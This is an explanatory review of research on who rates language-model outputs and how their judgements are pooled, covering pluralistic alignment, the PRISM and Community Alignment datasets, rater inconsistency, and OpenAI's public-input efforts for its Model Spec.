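| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Is this true, given what you know? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
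| How to check | Compare with designers' answers and with other raters | Compare raters with one another | Do not expect agreement | Do not expect agreement |
| How to pool | One verdict is usually enough | One verdict is usually enough | Keep the proportions | Majority rule is a starting point, but needs a moral defence |

The case for combining raters' answers to a factual question into a single verdict rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 11 raters each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 25 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote therefore helps only when raters are better than chance and do not share the same errors. It makes no sense for measuring a community's views, because reporting only the majority view of a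 community split 70–30 leaves out the split, which is what was being measured.

Whether it is a fault for raters to be unrepresentative also depends on their role. Coyne thinks the complaint is misplaced when raters are extending the designers' judgement. When they provide facts, variety matters more than exact proportions, since people in different situations may notice different harms. When they report a community's views, an unrepresentative sample will usually get those views wrong, though a few people who know the community well could in principle describe them accurately. Representativeness matters most when raters have authority, because their claim to decide for others depends on it.

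In real projects, raters do not fit neatly into one role. Coyne classes DeepMind's Sparrow as a case of evidence because raters judged whether it had broken specific rules. But DeepMind chose the rules, so the raters were arguably extending its judgement as well. Coyne also criticises InstructGPT's developers for testing whether raters could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, because this looks like seeking independent evidence. Extending the designers' judgement and gathering evidence need not conflict if the designers themselves wanted to know what those groups would find offensive, and Coyne allows for such combinations in principle. A more serious problem arises when a company presents its raters as independent but removes those who disagree with it, because it then appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control.

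Coyne's distinction rebuts the criticism that InstructGPT's raters were the wrong people for their task, but it doesn't show that a company's researchers should decide how a widely used model behaves. Coyne would let them decide matters such as tone, where the company has a legitimate interest in its product. Experts should judge whether a medication dose is correct, and community opinion should settle whether quoting a song's offensive lyrics is acceptable. On politically divisive questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne favours giving authority to a representative group. Dividing authority this way would require separate groups of raters and separate training data. Someone would also have to decide how much each group's judgments should count when they conflict, which again raises the question of who should decide.

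### Three ways to reflect disagreement

Developers who want a model to reflect the public's differing views must still decide what that means. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 per cent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change.

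A model can cover the range of views by setting out all three positions in one answer (Overton pluralism). It can reason consistently from a perspective the user specifies, such as the needs of people with limited mobility (steerable pluralism). Or it can match the population's shares, giving the three answers in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 over many samples (distributional pluralism).

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. An answer that lists all three positions may not show how many people hold each. A model that changes its answer when told to speak for a group may be repeating a stereotype, so a test must compare its answer with what members of that group think. Matching the share of people who hold each position suits a model that estimates public opinion, but a tool for public debate might deliberately give neglected arguments more space.

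Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 specified both an aim and a group of people to measure it against. Some of the 29 counted more than once, giving 38 entries: 18 on matching shares, 16 on following a perspective and four on covering views. None of those four examined whether a model covers the views held within a particular country or subgroup.

The choice of group can change the verdict entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80 per cent of people prefer option A, and in the second 20 per cent do. A model reverses them, predicting 20 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second. The overall average is the same for the people and the model:

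$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) = 0.5$$

A standard measure of error is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The model's error is 0 for the population as a whole but 0.6 for each group. A developer who checked only the overall average would conclude that the model was perfect, even though it got the majority view wrong in both groups. To find the error, the developer would need separate results for each group, with enough respondents in each for a reliable estimate.

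## Later tests of who gives feedback and how it is collected

### Letting different people choose the model

From 22 November to 22 December 2023, around the time the review was presented, its five authors worked with seven others to collect feedback in much the way they had recommended. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. A pseudonymous ID links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online research. The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the team recruited country by country so that a few countries would not dominate.

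Each participant was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Nobody told participants what a good answer was. In a survey beforehand, most had agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. Participants were split on whether it mattered that a model matched their values, with scores that averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely.

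The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of this movement is probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people, the top ten models were hard to separate, so a model could move several places in a modest regional sample without any real difference in people's preferences.

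They also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how the whole sample rated that model. Smaller groups more often picked a model that served the population worse. They then drew groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over. Drawing from a single demographic tended to leave people outside it worse off, and all-male groups chose worse for the whole US sample than representative groups did.

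All-white groups were an awkward exception. They appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose three quarters of a population is white, and two models receive these average ratings:

| | White people | Everyone else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
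| Model A | 73 | 60 | 69.75 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 69 |

An all-white group sees a gap of three points and usually picks A. A representative group sees a gap of less than one point and often picks B by chance. The all-white group therefore does slightly better on the overall average, while everyone else loses six points. This advantage depends on the groups being small, because no subgroup could choose a model with a higher average rating than the one the whole population would choose. But representative sampling alone does not protect a minority, because a large representative group would also choose A.

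No model suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45 per cent chance of receiving the top rating when it appeared with three randomly chosen others, compared with 25 per cent by luck alone. It often missed the top rating partly because people's tastes differ, and partly because even a good model answers some prompts badly.

PRISM still drew on English-speaking online workers, who were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models also had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer, which may have hidden differences that matter in longer replies.

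### When the options are too similar

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can choose only among the answers it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a rater who wants a religious one cannot express that preference by choosing among them.

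To see how common this is, the team, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and picked one of four answers to each. One answer was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. The team selected two others to represent opposite ends of a value dimension, and a third to represent a balanced position between them.

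The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (an emphasis on individual autonomy). A secular choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and the other dimension was scored in the same way. Each person's score was the average of their choices. In every country, people's scores varied widely around the middle. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive sides of the two dimensions. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

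Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41 per cent of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore describes where people and models fall on those dimensions, and does not mean that the other 59 per cent dislike what models write. The main analysis also leaves out every case where someone picked the ordinary Llama reply, the option closest to what a chatbot would normally produce.

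The more useful result for anyone collecting feedback concerns the sets of four answers that raters usually compare. Developers typically generate these independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. On average, only 15 per cent of such sets contained an answer with traditional values, and 30 per cent contained one with survival values. More randomness did not reliably help. If each answer independently has probability $p$ of expressing a value, the chance that a set of $n$ answers includes it is

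$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With four answers, 15 per cent coverage corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.04. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers to reach 60 per cent, far more than a rater can sensibly compare.

Negatively correlated sampling avoids this by making each answer less likely to resemble the others in its set. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values, although they mentioned neither in the instruction.

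The change also helped models learn. Several standard methods, including DPO, struggled to steer models towards particular values using PRISM's answers, even though those came from 21 models. The same methods did substantially better with varied sets of answers written by a single model. More varied raters would not have fixed this, because they could not have rated answers that PRISM didn't include. Creating these varied sets relies on a model's idea of what a traditional person would want to hear, which could be a caricature.

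The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see how people's opinions differ on a particular question.

### Training the same models on different people's ratings

PRISM's simulation concerned a choice between finished models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when different groups supply the training data, which is needed to tell whether raters pass on their views to a model.

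Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and "emotional awareness", giving 27,375 ratings. An uncensored model had written the answers, sometimes with instructions to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believed in patriarchy. They then used DPO to train seven small open models on different selections of these ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results.

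The choice of raters measurably affected the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between white and Black raters was similar. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so the amount of data cannot explain these effects.

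The choice of rating scale and the treatment of disagreement appeared to matter more:

| Training data compared | Difference in toxicity score | Same amount of data? |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | Yes |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | Probably not: the two-point version dropped neutral ratings |
| Every rating or a majority vote | 0.084 | Probably not: about 5,475 ratings became 1,761 verdicts |

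Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but a model trained on every rating may do better simply because it sees more examples. The problem is worst for their "full consensus" model, which was trained only on answers on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of answers, so only about 250 can have remained. This model reduced toxicity by 0.039, compared with 0.242 for the model trained on every rating.

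One comparison avoids much of this problem. Like a majority vote, averaging the ratings leaves one verdict per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating. A majority vote reduced it by 0.158, close to the 0.146 from picking one rater at random. This is unsurprising because each answer had about three raters using a five-point scale, and when all three chose different points, the researchers broke the tie at random. The result is a good reason not to take majority votes among a few people on a fine scale, but it is weaker evidence for preserving every disagreement, since averaging hides disagreement too.

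Ali and colleagues report that men found responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but this figure is an odds ratio. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45 per cent of men would. Members of the same group also often disagreed with one another. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness, and two people checked its scores on only 50 answers. If Black and white participants understood emotional awareness differently, a model could learn the Black participants' meaning well and still score lower because GPT-4o-mini applied a different one. The experiment shows that raters' views can affect a model, but it does not show which group's model is better.

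### Do ratings measure preferences?

Survey researchers know that people answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some feedback used to train language models also comes from people with no real opinion, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's ratings.

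In their most striking example, from PRISM, a participant wrote "Hello" and a model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores are hard to reconcile with a settled preference, though the other answers on the screen may have differed, and a plain greeting could look better beside a poor reply than beside a good one.

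Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer from the same model twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference made up on the spot, four showed confusion or inattention, and one showed a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings. The researchers classified cases partly by whether they thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content, which helps explain why they put every greeting under "no real preference".

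The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is harder to establish. Ghafouri and colleagues first report that 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20 per cent) received scores at least 15 points apart. But the answers were identical in only 65 of those pairs. In the other 71, a person may simply have preferred one answer to the other.

They also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56 per cent of pairs. That figure appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, described in an appendix. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four answers each, which gives as many as 48,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt. The larger pool may therefore consist mostly of such pairs. If so, the 56 per cent would largely measure ordinary preferences for one answer over another.

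A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives better evidence. Its 100 participants rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided that they were equivalent, but wording clearly affected some people's judgements.

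### Does filtering inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. They measured inconsistency for each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, as

$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from a random selection of the person's ratings}}$$

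A low ratio counts as consistent. Rating everything as very harmful would not automatically produce a low ratio, because both variances would be small. Someone who rated every self-harm request at 95 and every finance request at 5 would look extremely consistent, and more so than someone who rated a request for instructions differently from a request for safety advice. The measure compares different requests on the same theme, so careful distinctions between them can look like instability. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

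The choice of raters could still change the verdicts used in training. The researchers simulated panels of five people who decided by majority whether each request was harmful. They report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. In the appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Together, these 28 changes would fit the 18.6 per cent figure if the dataset had about 150 requests. If that is how they calculated it, removing inconsistent raters changed only about 11 per cent of verdicts. Small random panels also produce some reversals by chance, and the researchers do not report how many to expect.

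Removing the less consistent half of raters would also remove the more lenient half, which would change whose standards the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown such filtering to produce a better reward model. A cheaper first step is to ask raters to judge a few items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of items would be enough to identify people who answer almost at random, and would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

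### How OpenAI has used public input

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company revises the document as models improve and as it learns from use and public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes a major update that February to outside feedback and the company's own research.

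OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more systematic attempt to involve the public. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to reflect different opinions, so the answers were less likely to be nearly identical.

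OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not review themselves. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, so a different model might have given a different figure. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced GPT-5 Thinking's interpretation.

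OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by a researcher and others by a model. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording, while others changed a principle. The company adopted some, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible. Its internal reviewers also considered risks that a single conversation would not reveal, such as people using a permissive rule for large-scale political manipulation. Participants had judged each answer without weighing such trade-offs, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence to a company that kept the authority.

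In January 2026, OpenAI released more feedback from the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for a good answer. Participants rated criteria from −10 (a model should avoid this) to +10 (a model should do this) and could add their own. The criteria record some of the reasons for participants' preferences, which ordinary comparisons between answers leave out.

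The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The shorter "core" version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

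They tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. When two answers received different scores under the criteria, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The criteria predicted the order of two answers in the group's averaged ranking about 75 per cent of the time. Some of that gap is expected, because averaging removes the differences between people that make individual choices hard to predict.
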